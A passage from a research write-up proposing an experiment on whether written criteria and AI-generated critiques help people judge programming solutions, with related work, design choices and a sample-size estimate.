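| Criteria-guided critique | The list and a critique based on it | 70 |

With these results, criteria would add 8 points for someone working alone but only 4 for someone who already had a critique. The difference, (70 − 66) − (68 − 60) = −4, would suggest that the criteria and the critique draw attention to some of the same faults. If the model that wrote the critiques could decide correctly 75 per cent of the time by itself, people in all four conditions would do worse than the baseline that Recchia and colleagues recommend, which is simply accepting the model's decisions.

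Existing studies cover parts of this design. Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues compared unaided people with people who had free-form critiques. Zhang and colleagues tested criteria alone but had no unaided condition. Bai and colleagues' general comments and iRULER resemble the two critique conditions, but the researchers scored revised essays instead of decisions.

The tasks could be programming problems, with hidden tests to determine which solutions work. About half the solutions should be correct, so that an evaluator gains nothing by rejecting everything. Each person would work in all four conditions, and different people would see a given solution under different conditions. No one would see the same solution twice, which avoids a possible problem in the RubricBench experiment, where an annotator who judged a pair twice might have remembered the first decision.

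The hardest choice is who writes the criteria. Criteria that contain the answer, like the one about the starting dose in *Rubrics as Rewards*, would greatly raise accuracy, but a supervisor who doesn't know the answer can't write them. The person writing the criteria should therefore see the problem but not the solution or the test results. Because of criteria drift, that person should also try the criteria on a few practice answers and revise them before the experiment begins.

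Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. It would need about 350 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Thirty people who each made 12 decisions per condition would give 360. Decisions by the same person, or about the same solution, aren't fully independent, so a safe number would be somewhat higher. Researchers could start more cheaply by repeating the RubricBench experiment with new annotators and adding a group with no rubric.
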